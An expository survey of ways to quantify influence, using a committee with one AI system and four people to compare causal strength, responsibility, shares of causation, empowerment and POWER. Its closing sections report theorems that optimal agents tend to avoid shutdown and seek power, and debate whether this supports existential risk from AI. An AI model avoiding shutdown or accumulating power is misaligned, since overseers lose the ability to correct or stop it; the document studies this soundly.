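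In the committee, the information flow to the result is 0.66 bits from the AI system's vote and 0.011 bits from a person's. The AI system is pivotal seven times as often as a person, but its influence by this measure is nearly 60 times as large, because small effects barely reduce uncertainty. Setting one person's vote moves the motion's chance of passing only between 7/16 and 9/16, so knowing that vote barely helps predict the result. If the other four votes are also fixed from outside, and the flow is averaged over their possible patterns, the values become 0.875 and 0.125 bits, and the ratio is seven again. Both calculations are correct, so a ratio of influences in bits means little unless one knows what else was held fixed.

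Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, tried to settle such choices by first writing down what a measure should satisfy. They draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and ask how strong an arrow, or a set of arrows, is. They propose five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the remaining arrows must be able to account for all the observed dependence between variables.
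- If *X* is the only cause of *Y* and nothing else connects them, the strength of the arrow is their mutual information.
- The strength of an arrow into *Y* depends only on how *Y* responds to its direct causes and on how often those causes take each combination of values.
- The strength is at least the mutual information between *X* and *Y* that remains once *Y*'s other direct causes are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

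The average causal effect violates the first postulate because effects can cancel out in the average. Plain mutual information fails because a common cause can produce it. Conditioning on the other causes of the outcome removes that problem but can hide real influence. Suppose two officials almost always give the same order, and a machine obeys only the first. Once the second official's order is known, the first one's adds almost no information about what the machine does, so the measure is close to zero even though the first official controls the machine. Janzing and colleagues reject transfer entropy for a similar reason.

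Information flow fails as a measure of how strongly *X* acts on *Y*, whether or not the other causes of *Y* are held fixed. If they are not, it can be zero even when *X* affects *Y*, because effects can cancel out. If they are, it depends on whether *X* affects the other cause or the other cause affects *X*, which should not matter.

Their own measure treats an arrow as a wire. One cuts the wire from *X* to *Y* and feeds the loose end with random values that occur as often as *X*'s usual values but are independent of everything else. The strength of the arrow is how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones. With *Z* standing for *Y*'s other direct causes, this is

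C(*X* → *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*, *z*) log₂ [P(*y* | *x*, *z*) / Σ P(*x′*) P(*y* | *x′*, *z*)].

One example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also keener to have it. Cutting the wire means handing out the same number of doses at random and comparing the infections in each age group.

Cutting the AI system's wire in the committee replaces its vote with a coin toss independent of that vote. If the people are unanimous, the outcome stays the same. Otherwise, the coin toss determines the outcome instead of the AI system's vote, a difference of 1 bit. The people are divided in 14 of the 16 cases, so the strength is 0.875 bits. The same reasoning gives 0.125 bits for a person. When the causes are independent, the measure reduces to the conditional mutual information that Janzing and colleagues reject for the general case.

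The strength of a set of arrows is not the sum of their individual strengths. If five voters all copy one source and the majority decides, cutting one or two voters' arrows has no effect, so each arrow has zero strength on its own. Cutting all five destroys the source's entire influence, so together they have a strength of 1 bit.

The measure also depends on how *X* usually behaves. If the AI system voted yes on every motion, a random replacement with the same frequencies would also vote yes every time, so the strength would be zero, although the system's average causal effect would still be 7/8. Janzing and colleagues chose this because they wanted to measure "factual" influence. Letting *X* take whatever pattern of values carries the most information would measure potential influence instead. They don't claim that every reasonable measure must meet their postulates, and they accept that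 the right measure may depend on its purpose. Theirs is unsuitable for assessing what an AI system could do, because it falls to zero if the system has so far behaved predictably.

### Responsibility for what happened

Looking back at a single outcome raises the problem of the unanimous vote, in which nobody was pivotal. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend a definition of cause that Halpern had developed with Pearl. On that definition, an action can be a cause even if the outcome didn't depend on it, provided that the outcome would have depended on it after some changes elsewhere. Those changes must leave the outcome in place as long as the action itself stays the same. If *k* is the smallest number of changes that will do, the *degree of responsibility* is

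1 / (*k* + 1),

and anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of zero.

If a candidate wins an election by 6–5, each of the six supporters is pivotal, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote mattered, so *k* is 5 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 1,001–0 victory, each supporter's responsibility is 1/501.

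Whether someone counts as a cause, and how responsible they are, can depend on how much detail the model includes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. In a model that contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes, each with a responsibility of 1/2. If the model also includes variables for whose rock hits the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. Suzy's responsibility then rises to 1 if the case in which she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses is allowed, but stays at 1/2 if that case is excluded because Billy never misses.

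Suppose the committee passes a motion unanimously. The AI system's vote would have been decisive if any one person had voted no, because the other three people could not have passed the motion by themselves. A person's vote would have been decisive if the AI system had voted no, because the motion would then have needed all four people. In both cases *k* is 1, so the AI system and each person have a responsibility of 1/2, although the AI system's chance of being pivotal is seven times a person's.

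The two measures disagree because the chance of being pivotal depends on how many patterns of votes make a member decisive, whereas responsibility depends only on the fewest changes needed to reach such a pattern. Four different single changes would have made the AI system decisive and only one would have made a given person decisive, but their responsibility is equal because each needs only one change. The AI system's switch counts as one change even though it moves three votes. If the model had a separate variable for each of the seven votes, three others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, and a person's responsibility would fall to 1/4.

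This makes the measure a poor guide to who has more influence, but it has other uses. Chockler and Halpern apply it to the reliability of computer systems, where a responsibility of 1 means that the component's failure alone would change the result, and a responsibility of 1/3 means that no two failures would change it. Chockler (2016) adds in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

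Responsibility is calculated from the actual facts, which agents often don't know when they act. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as its average responsibility across the situations it considers possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, one with live bullets and the others with blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame can also be measured relative to what the agent should have known. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has no blame relative to what they believed, but may have a high degree of blame relative to what they would have known if they had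 checked as they should.

Averaging over possible situations again gives the committee's members different scores. If the AI system votes yes and expects the others to toss coins, it will be pivotal in 14 of the 16 cases, part of a unanimous vote in one, which counts as ½, and on the losing side in one. Its degree of blame for passing the motion is (14 + ½)/16, or 0.91. A person who votes yes with the same expectation has a degree of blame of 5/16, or 0.31. These figures are close to the 0.925 and 0.306 from Abizadeh and Vetta's recursive measure, which also gives partial credit to members of needlessly large majorities.

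The definitions could inform a judgement of moral blame, but they leave out the agent's intentions and what else the agent could have done, so they can't settle it by themselves. For example, an official who could have chosen a harmless alternative may get the same score as one who had no harmless option.

### Shares of the cause

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, count all the ways an action helped to bring about an outcome, rather than looking for the nearest case in which it was decisive. They start from a test that legal theorists use when an outcome has more causes than it needed. Under this test, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of events that actually happened and were together sufficient for the outcome. For example, suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No one walker was necessary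 for the rescue, but each walker's action counts as a cause because any two walkers form a sufficient set in which both are necessary.

An agent's degree of causation is then the number of sufficient sets in which its action was necessary, divided by the sum of these numbers across all agents. After a unanimous vote in the committee, the AI system is necessary in 14 sets, which consist of itself and one, two or three of the people. Each person is necessary in two sets, one with only the AI system and one with the other three people. The AI system's share is therefore 14/22, or 64%, and each person's is 2/22, or 9%. These shares equal the committee's values on the normalized Banzhaf index, and Braham and van Hees prove that their measure generalizes this index.

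The usual legal version of the test is stricter and counts only sets in which *every* action was necessary. Braham and van Hees reject it as a basis for measurement because of how it treats a committee in which one member can pass a motion alone, while the other four need three votes among them. After a unanimous vote, the strict version gives the powerful member 1/13 of the causation and each of the others 3/13, because the powerful member belongs to only one such set and each of the others belongs to three. Also counting the larger sets in which only the powerful member's vote was necessary raises that member's share to 11/23 and lowers each of the others' to 3/23.

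An agent's share of the causation also depends on how actions are counted. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would have killed all the fish. Each firm has a third of the causation. If one firm buys another and dumps both toxins, each of the two remaining firms gets half, although the river receives the same poison. Braham and van Hees correct this by treating each toxin as a separate action and adding up each firm's total, so the larger firm gets two thirds. Treating the AI system's three votes as three actions in the same way lowers its share of a unanimous decision from 64% to 3/7, or 43%.

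Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, accept the test but object to starting with shares, an objection they had also made about voting power. When three people all vote yes, each has a third of the causation under both majority rule and unanimity, even though a single voter could have stopped the motion only under unanimity. They argue for measuring each voter's absolute contribution first and deriving shares only if something, such as a fine, needs to be divided.

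Their alternative uses Coleman's power to prevent action. A voter's score is the fraction of winning coalitions, among those the yes voters could have formed among themselves, in which that voter was critical. This gives each voter 1 under unanimity and 1/2 under majority rule. After a unanimous vote in the committee, the AI system gets 14/16 and each person gets 2/16, the same as their chances of being pivotal. If only the AI system and one person voted yes, both get 1, because both were needed to win. The person's vote then mattered as much as the AI system's three votes, even though the person's potential influence is small.

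Felsenthal and Machover also show that, paradoxically, a voter's share of the causation can fall when it gains votes. Seven voters have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 11. After a unanimous yes vote, the largest voter's share is 11/23, or 47.8%. If that voter takes over one of the single votes and everyone again votes yes, its share falls to 17/36, or 47.2%. Similarly, a polluter that bought a smaller polluter and dumped both firms' waste could end up paying less of the fine. The largest voter's absolute score is 1 in both votes, since no motion can pass without it.

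In the published version of their paper, Braham and van Hees answer a related objection by arguing that moving votes from one person to another changes what each person's action does, and so creates a different causal situation whose shares needn't follow from the old ones. This makes the result consistent but hardly acceptable as a way of dividing a fine. Their method of splitting actions does remove the paradox. If each of the 16 votes is a separate action, the largest voter's share rises from 6/16 to 7/16. But after any unanimous vote, that method gives each member a share equal to their share of the votes, whatever the quota, and so loses the difference between votes and influence that voting theory was developed to capture.

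### When one vote sways another

All these calculations assume that members vote without affecting each other. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, drop that assumption. Suppose A, B and C decide by majority, B always copies A, and all three vote no. On the usual definition A was not pivotal, because changing only A's vote leaves two votes against. But if A had voted yes, B would have too and the motion would have passed, so in a causal sense A did decide the result.

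One measure defines a member's voting power as the probability that the result would have been different if the member had voted differently, including through the effect on other members' votes. If member A influences member B's vote but not the reverse, A would have voted the same way even if B had voted differently.

The measure connects the two families because it works with any amount of information. If one knows how everyone voted and how they would have responded, it applies to that one decision, and each member's power is either 1 or 0. If one knows only some of this, it averages over the possibilities. If one knows nothing about particular votes, it becomes a forward-looking measure of power in general. When B agrees with A 90% of the time because of A's influence, and C votes independently, A has a power of 0.9, although A's chance of being pivotal in the ordinary sense is only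 0.5.

Beisbart and Bovens prove that the two values are equal whenever a member's vote has no effect on the others, even if the votes are correlated for some other reason. A member's influence therefore depends on why votes agree. A gains a great deal of influence if B takes advice from A, but none if they agree only because they read the same newspaper. Voting records alone may look the same in both cases.

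Suppose one person on the committee always copies the AI system while the other three people vote independently. The AI system and its follower have four votes between them, so the motion passes if they vote yes and fails if they vote no, since the other three can't reach four. The AI system's power rises from 7/8 to 1, and that of each independent person falls from 1/8 to zero. The follower still scores 1/8, because changing their vote alone would sometimes change the result. An ordinary count of deciding votes would still give the AI system 7/8, even though persuading one person has made it a dictator.

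Applying this measure requires knowing how one member would have responded to another's vote, and data on how often they agree are not always enough. Someone who agrees with A nine times in ten may follow A on most issues and ignore A on the rest, or may follow A on most and deliberately vote the opposite way on others. In the example, both happen to give the same general power of 0.9, but they can give A different amounts of power over a particular decision.

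### Whether causation comes in degrees

The backward-looking measures assume that one thing can contribute more than another to a particular outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Carolina Sartorio argued in 2020 that causation doesn't come in degrees, and Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2022 that it does. Baron, Beebee and colleagues also reject degrees of causation in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (2025).

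Much of the case for degrees of causation comes from ordinary practice. Courts divide liability between several people who caused the same damage. Scientists and the public ask which policy contributed most to the death toll of COVID-19, an example from Demirtas. If such practices make sense, and they make sense only if causation has degrees, then causation has degrees.

Supporters also cite experiments in which people rate how much one thing caused another and often choose a point in the middle of the scale. This evidence is weak because the middling ratings may partly reflect doubt about whether something was a cause at all. O'Neill and colleagues found in 2022 that people were less confident in these ratings than in extreme ones.

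A case from Sartorio tests the argument from practice. Three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake. All of the first person's liquid reaches the water, all of the second person's evaporates, and a single drop of the third person's gets through. The first person seems more culpable than the third, and a natural explanation is that the first was more of a cause of the pollution. Baron and colleagues reply that the first person caused more pollution, which can explain the difference in culpability even if causation doesn't come in degrees.

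That reply works for litres and money, but a motion either passes or fails, and nobody can cause more of its passing than someone else. For outcomes like this, Baron and colleagues turn to other facts that come in degrees, such as how negligent people were or how necessary each person's part was. Whatever makes someone "more of a cause" could directly justify holding them more liable, without appealing to degrees of causation. They recognize that one could use the same reasoning to dispense with causation itself, so at this stage they claim only that degrees of causation are unnecessary.

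They also argue that no single quantity could measure how much each agent contributed to an outcome. They imagine that one author of their paper had the idea without which it would not exist, another spent the most hours on work that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, such as deciding who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions. Asking which author contributed the most *causing* adds nothing. A combined score would need a stable way to rank the authors across all these respects, and they argue that none exists.

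The committee's unanimous vote gives some support to this argument:

| Measure | AI system | Each person |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern: responsibility | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Braham and van Hees: share, one action per member | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Braham and van Hees: share, one action per vote | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Felsenthal and Machover: power to prevent | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The votes and the rule are not in dispute, so no further fact about the vote could show which row is right. An engineer looking for a single point of failure can use the first row, and a court dividing a fine can use shares. Readers would learn very little from a report that an AI system was "64% of the cause" of a decision unless it also explained how that figure was calculated.

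A defender of degrees of causation can accept all this and say that there are several kinds of degree, each suited to different purposes. Baron and colleagues object that this leaves unclear why all of them should count as degrees of *causation*. For measuring influence, whether they share that name matters less than the paper's other conclusion, that one has to specify which quantity is meant.

Their argument also covers only particular events. They find it plausible that causes in general can be stronger or weaker, as when smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in some population. The average causal effect and the strength of an arrow measure this general kind of strength. Someone who accepts that no member caused *this* motion to pass more than another did can therefore still hold that the AI system's votes usually have more effect.

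## Influence as the number of futures an agent can select

One can measure an agent's potential influence in bits as the most information its actions could carry about the outcome, regardless of how it usually acts. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this as a general measure of influence in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) and called it *empowerment*.

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that could guide an animal or a robot when it has no particular task. Engineers usually guide a system with a utility function, which scores situations by how desirable they are, but they have to design a new one for each task. In a companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues point out that many of the things organisms seek widen their choices. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move to new places, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In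 the board game Othello, having many moves available is usually an advantage. Keeping its options open is therefore a reasonable strategy for an agent that doesn't know what it will need.

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can reliably bring about and tell apart, not on how many actions it has, since many actions may do the same thing. If an agent has a hundred actions but always perceives the same result, it has no control over the world by this measure. If it can reliably bring about either of two states that it can tell apart, it has two futures to choose from. Calculating empowerment requires knowing what an agent can do and what it can sense afterwards, but not what it wants.

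### Channel capacity

In information theory, a *channel* is anything that turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, such as a noisy telephone line. Its *capacity* is the largest mutual information between input and output that any pattern of inputs can achieve. This is also the highest rate at which one can send messages through the channel reliably. Empowerment treats an agent's actions as the input and what it later senses as the output. For a sequence of *n* actions from a starting state *s*, the *n-step empowerment* is

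E(*s*) = max I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *S*ₙ | *s*),

where *S*ₙ is what the agent senses after the last action, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of *n* actions. The probabilities linking actions to results must come from interventions, so empowerment is Ay and Polani's information flow with the agent's behaviour chosen to make it as large as possible.

If chance plays no part, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the result. This is largest when all reachable results are equally likely, and empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of results the agent can distinguish. For example, an agent on an endless square grid can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits respectively.

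With noise, different actions can lead to the same result, and the best distribution over action sequences is harder to find. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability, then calculates how much each sequence's results differ from those of the whole mixture. It raises the probability of sequences with distinctive results, lowers the probability of the others, and rescales them all to add up to 1. It repeats these steps until the estimated capacity barely changes.

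### Why habits do not count

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use a simple case to show why the measure needs the best distribution. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks actions at random, it ends up in the first state 99% of the time, and its action carries only about 0.08 bits of information about the result. Yet the agent can choose either state with certainty. If it takes the unusual action half the time, the figure rises to 1 bit, which correctly describes a choice between two futures. (Jung and colleagues give these figures as about 0.05 and 0.69 nats, a nat being about 1.44 bits.)

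Assuming random behaviour can understate an agent's influence even more over several steps. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions that lead to different results, but it can also fall into a trap it can never escape. If it acts at random, its effective number of choices falls from 2 after one step to 1.14 after five, because many of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. With the best distribution over sequences, the number stays at 2.

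Empowerment is about 0.53 bits both for the gardener who opens the greenhouse vent every day and for the one who tosses a coin, because the vent works equally well in both cases. A measure based on actual behaviour would give the first gardener no influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare measuring empowerment to removing whatever controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

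The best distribution is therefore a device for scoring a state, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes it, and not a prediction of how the agent will behave. Following it is also not a method for gaining empowerment, because an agent that wants more empowerment has to move to states with higher scores, which may require quite different actions.

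### The committee

Each committee member's vote is a channel with two inputs, yes and no, and two outputs, pass and fail. If the other members toss coins, the result differs from the AI system's vote one time in 16 and from a person's vote seven times in 16. A mismatch is equally likely whether the member votes yes or no, so an even split between the two votes carries the most information about the result. Empowerment therefore equals the information flow from a vote decided by coin toss, which is 1 − H(1/16) = 0.663 bits for the AI system and 1 − H(7/16) = 0.011 bits for each person.

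The empowerment ratio is about 59 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for the Banzhaf index, because empowerment grows roughly with the square of a member's chance of being pivotal, ψ. When ψ is small, empowerment is about 0.72ψ² bits, so halving ψ cuts empowerment to about a quarter. Squaring the 7-to-1 ratio gives 49 to 1, and the actual ratio is higher because the approximation is too low when ψ is large. In an electorate of *N* voters who each vote by coin toss, ψ shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so each voter's empowerment shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*.

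The ratio of 59 to 1 compares how quickly members could send a message to someone outside the room who learns only which motions pass. Over a long series of motions, the AI system needs about 1.5 motions for each bit of the message, and a person needs about 88. The other ratio compares what their votes are worth in Morriss's £1 million bet on a single motion, where a person's vote is worth a seventh as much as the AI system's. Influence over a decision is usually more like the bet than the message, so the ratio of 59 to 1 is a poor description of how unequal the members are.

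The figures also depend on what counts as noise. *Contextual empowerment* is the average of the capacities calculated separately for each situation the agent can recognize. Salge and colleagues note that distinguishing more situations never lowers this average. A person's empowerment rises from 0.011 to 0.069 bits if they know how the AI system is voting, and to 0.125 bits, which equals their ψ, if they know how everyone else is voting. The AI system's empowerment also equals its ψ if it knows all the other votes, so Penrose's measure is the average empowerment of a member with that knowledge.

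Knowing this doesn't help a person get motions passed, because voting yes was already the best way to support one. Their score rises only because the measure no longer counts the other members' votes as noise.

### Acting blind and reacting

The original definition of empowerment is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before observing any of the results. *Closed-loop* empowerment lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far.

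Observing before acting can give an agent complete control where it would otherwise have none. Suppose the lever that works a greenhouse vent has an even chance of being reversed each day, and a light shows which way it works. If the gardener must choose which way to push before seeing the light, the vent is equally likely to end up open or shut, so the push carries no information about the vent's position. A gardener who can see the light first controls the vent completely and has 1 bit of influence.

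When an agent reacts to what it sees, ordinary mutual information is no longer suitable, because some of the connection between actions and observations comes from the world's effect on the agent. Philippe Capdepuy therefore replaced it with *directed information*, a change that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts as the right starting point. For actions *A* and observations *S* over *T* steps, it is

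I(*A* → *S*) = Σ I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ; *S*ₜ | *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps *t* from 1 to *T*. At each step, the formula counts only what the actions so far tell one about the next observation that the earlier observations did not. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest value that any way of reacting can achieve. It can't be lower than open-loop empowerment, because an agent that can react is also free to ignore what it sees.

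Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to make the calculation much harder. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a noisy grid world in which feedback makes a great difference. If an agent starts in the open centre and follows a fixed plan, a longer plan makes it more likely to be sent back to the start. Open-loop empowerment is therefore lower in the centre than in a narrow corridor in a corner. An agent that can react has more options in the centre the further ahead it looks, so closed-loop empowerment is higher in the centre than in the corridor.

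Open-loop figures are easier to compute and may be adequate over a few steps. They are much less suitable for people, companies or AI systems that revise their plans as they go, because much of these agents' influence consists of correcting what has gone wrong.

### Agents that seek empowerment

If empowerment captures something useful, an agent that tries only to increase it should behave sensibly without having a goal. Klyubin and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a simulated cart that had a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Before each push, it calculated how much influence over the pole's angle it would have in each of the two resulting states, based on the 1,024 possible sequences of ten further pushes. It then chose the push that led to more influence.

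The agent balanced the pole upright without being told to. A pole near the upright position can still fall to either side, but one that has tilted too far will fall whatever the agent does, so empowerment there is zero. Empowerment was highest, by 0.07 bits, in states where the pole leaned to one side but was swinging back towards the vertical, but the agent could not reach and maintain those states by its own actions.

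Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let an agent rebuild its surroundings in a small world made of blocks. A stream of lava separated the agent from the larger part of the world. The agent had 12 possible actions, including moving, picking up a block and putting one down. It scored each action by simulating 1,000 random sequences of 15 further steps and counting the different locations it could reach.

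The agent typically picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed to the other side within 50 turns. It never touched the lava, although the researchers had set no penalty for dying. A dead agent can't move, so all its actions have the same result and its empowerment is zero. The researchers also did not program a plan to build a bridge. Carrying the block and then placing it over the lava each increased the number of places the agent could reach.

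It is less clear how much these successes are due to empowerment alone, because the experimenters also chose the horizon, the sensors and the available actions. Jung and colleagues had an agent swing a two-part robot up into a handstand and keep it there, but they gave the agent a special "balance" action that worked only near the handstand, and they set the horizon and the amount of noise by trial and error. They acknowledge that an empowerment-seeking agent would fail at holding a pendulum at an arbitrary angle. Empowerment is well suited to their tasks because, like the lava world, they reward avoiding states from which the agent cannot recover.

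Jung and colleagues compared empowerment with RMAX, a learning algorithm given an explicit goal, in a test where the agent had to learn how a pendulum moved. The empowerment-seeking agent settled into steady behaviour after 3 attempts, whereas RMAX took between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the possible states. RMAX ended up performing better, scoring about 78 against 56. The speed comparison is not quite even, because RMAX also had to discover where the goal was and used a different method to model the pendulum.

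Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, pre-trained agents to seek high-empowerment states in a grid world and then trained them to reach particular cells. They did 835 of these later training runs for each of the simpler learning algorithms. Pre-training made those algorithms learn faster but did not clearly improve PPO, a more advanced algorithm.

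These results are better evidence that empowerment can rank one agent's situations than that it can compare different agents. The agents on the cart and in the lava world only had to pick the highest-scoring of a few next states. Squaring every score would have changed the ratios between scores but not the agents' choices.

### What an agent can sense

Empowerment counts only the effects that reach an agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a pushable box to the endless grid. When the agent could see where the box was, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. When it could not see the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it could still push the box to the same places.

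They defend this as a way to decide which differences count. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right for someone who only looks at the page, but not for someone who also feels their hands move. They use the agent's own perception to determine whether those are two outcomes or one. They accept that, as a consequence, a person who never perceives a neuron's activity has no empowerment over it, even if a neurosurgeon can see the person making it fire.

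That may be reasonable for a robot deciding what to do, since it can't aim at differences it will never detect. It is less reasonable for comparing how much two agents affect the world. The committee shows how far the results can shift when only the members' information changes:

| What members learn after the vote | AI system | Each person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the motion passed | 0.663 bits | 0.011 bits | 59 |
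| The total number of yes votes | 0.774 bits | 0.119 bits | 6.5 |
| How each member voted | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

Publishing the total gives each person about ten times as much empowerment, and publishing every vote gives all five members equal empowerment. But the voting rule is the same in each row, and nobody's ability to pass a motion has changed. Once the members can see individual votes, each one can always produce two different results, even if the only difference is in the record of how they voted.

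One reply is to replace the agent's sensors with a description of the world that is the same for everyone. Some early work in effect did this by assuming that the agent could see the whole state of the world. This sensible change removes the advantage of better sensors, but someone still has to choose the outcome partition. The committee's members have equal empowerment if the description includes every vote, but very unequal empowerment if it includes only the result. The definition of empowerment gives no more weight to outcomes people care about than to trivial ones.

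### Influence that nobody uses

Another objection is that empowerment counts everything an agent could do, including things it never would. In the block world, Salge and colleagues also tested an agent that could dig but not climb. It usually stayed on the surface, since digging would have left it stuck in a hole with fewer places to go, but its empowerment still included all the places it could have reached by digging. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent could return.

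A maximum over all possible behaviour also seems to assume that the agent knows how to use its options, which is why the remote control to the universe with unexplained buttons is a difficult case. But the calculation can include some kinds of ignorance. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. It has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, and none if it has no idea, because it can't connect any move with a particular final position. Similarly, if each button on the remote control is equally likely to do anything, every button has the same chance of producing a given result, so the remote control provides zero empowerment when the calculation is based on what its holder knows.

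This accounts for missing information but not for poor judgement. Someone who has the manual but can't plan more than one step ahead gets the same score as a perfect planner, unless the model excludes plans this person could never come up with.

Even for a competent agent, potential influence may be a poor guide to who currently makes the decisions. Suppose the AI system always votes with the majority of the four people. The people would then decide every motion except those on which they split evenly, but the system would keep its 0.663 bits. Defenders of empowerment can reply that it is meant to measure this retained potential, because the system could stop deferring at the next vote and the rule would not prevent it. The figure is useful to someone worried about what the system might do, but finding out who decided past motions requires the causal measures of exercised influence and a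 record of how the members voted and why.

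## Influence as the ability to reach many possible goals

Empowerment gives equal weight to all futures that an agent can tell apart, including those nobody would want. Another family of measures defines an agent's power by how well it could achieve many different goals it might have.

Measures of *goal-attainment power* evaluate how well an agent would do at each of many possible goals if it pursued them. Considering many goals separates power from luck, because an agent that gets what it wants only by luck would fail if it wanted something else. The measures differ in which goals they include, how competently they assume the agent would act, and how they combine the results.

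### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave an early formal version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to clarify a debate about *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would all pursue certain things because those things are useful for almost any goal. Survival is a standard example, since an agent that dies loses all power to pursue its goals (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025).

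Turner and colleagues represent a goal by a *reward function* R, which assigns each state a number for how good it is. The agent collects a reward at every step, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward of an agent that starts in state *s* and acts optimally for R. POWER averages this over a distribution *D* of reward functions:

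POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where E stands for the average. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front converts a total that would grow without limit as γ approaches 1 into an average reward per step.

For example, suppose an agent can move to any of *k* end states, where it stays forever, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the end state with the highest reward. The chance that all *k* rewards are below *x* is *x*ᵏ, so the highest reward is *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. POWER is therefore 0.5 with one end state, 0.67 with two, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred.

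An option adds less to an agent's POWER if the agent can't keep it. If the agent can either stay where it is or visit one other state from which it must come straight back, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 0.67 for the least patient agents (γ near 0) to 0.58 for the most patient (γ near 1), who care more about having to leave again.

An agent with no choice at all scores 0.5 by luck, just as a voter with no influence is on the winning side half the time. Suppose the result of the committee's vote lasts forever and the other members vote by tossing coins. The AI system gets the result it prefers with probability 15/16, so its POWER is 15/16 × 2/3 + 1/16 × 1/3 = 0.646. A person gets the result they prefer with probability 9/16, so their POWER is 0.521. After subtracting 0.5 from both scores, the AI system has seven times as much left as a person. The remainder is exactly a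 sixth of each member's chance of being pivotal, so on this committee POWER is Penrose's measure on a different scale.

### Why more options usually win

The best-known use of POWER is a set of theorems about what optimal agents tend to do. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two permanent states. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of the room's states makes entering the room the best choice. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and entering the room is best in four of them.

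Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for environments in which one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another. They conclude that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. An agent therefore does better by staying alive under most reward functions, even though most of them differ greatly from the game's actual score.

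Seeking POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions, because POWER is an average, which a few excellent outcomes can raise without helping most of those functions. The theorems also assume that agents act optimally, which real agents rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop this assumption and consider decision-makers that range from optimal to random.

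### What the theorems leave open

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that results of this kind do not support the case for existential risk from AI. That case requires that a wide range of agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. This is a much stronger claim than that power would help them. Money helps with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

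The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. An agent could also seek POWER for a benevolent purpose, such as saving the whales.

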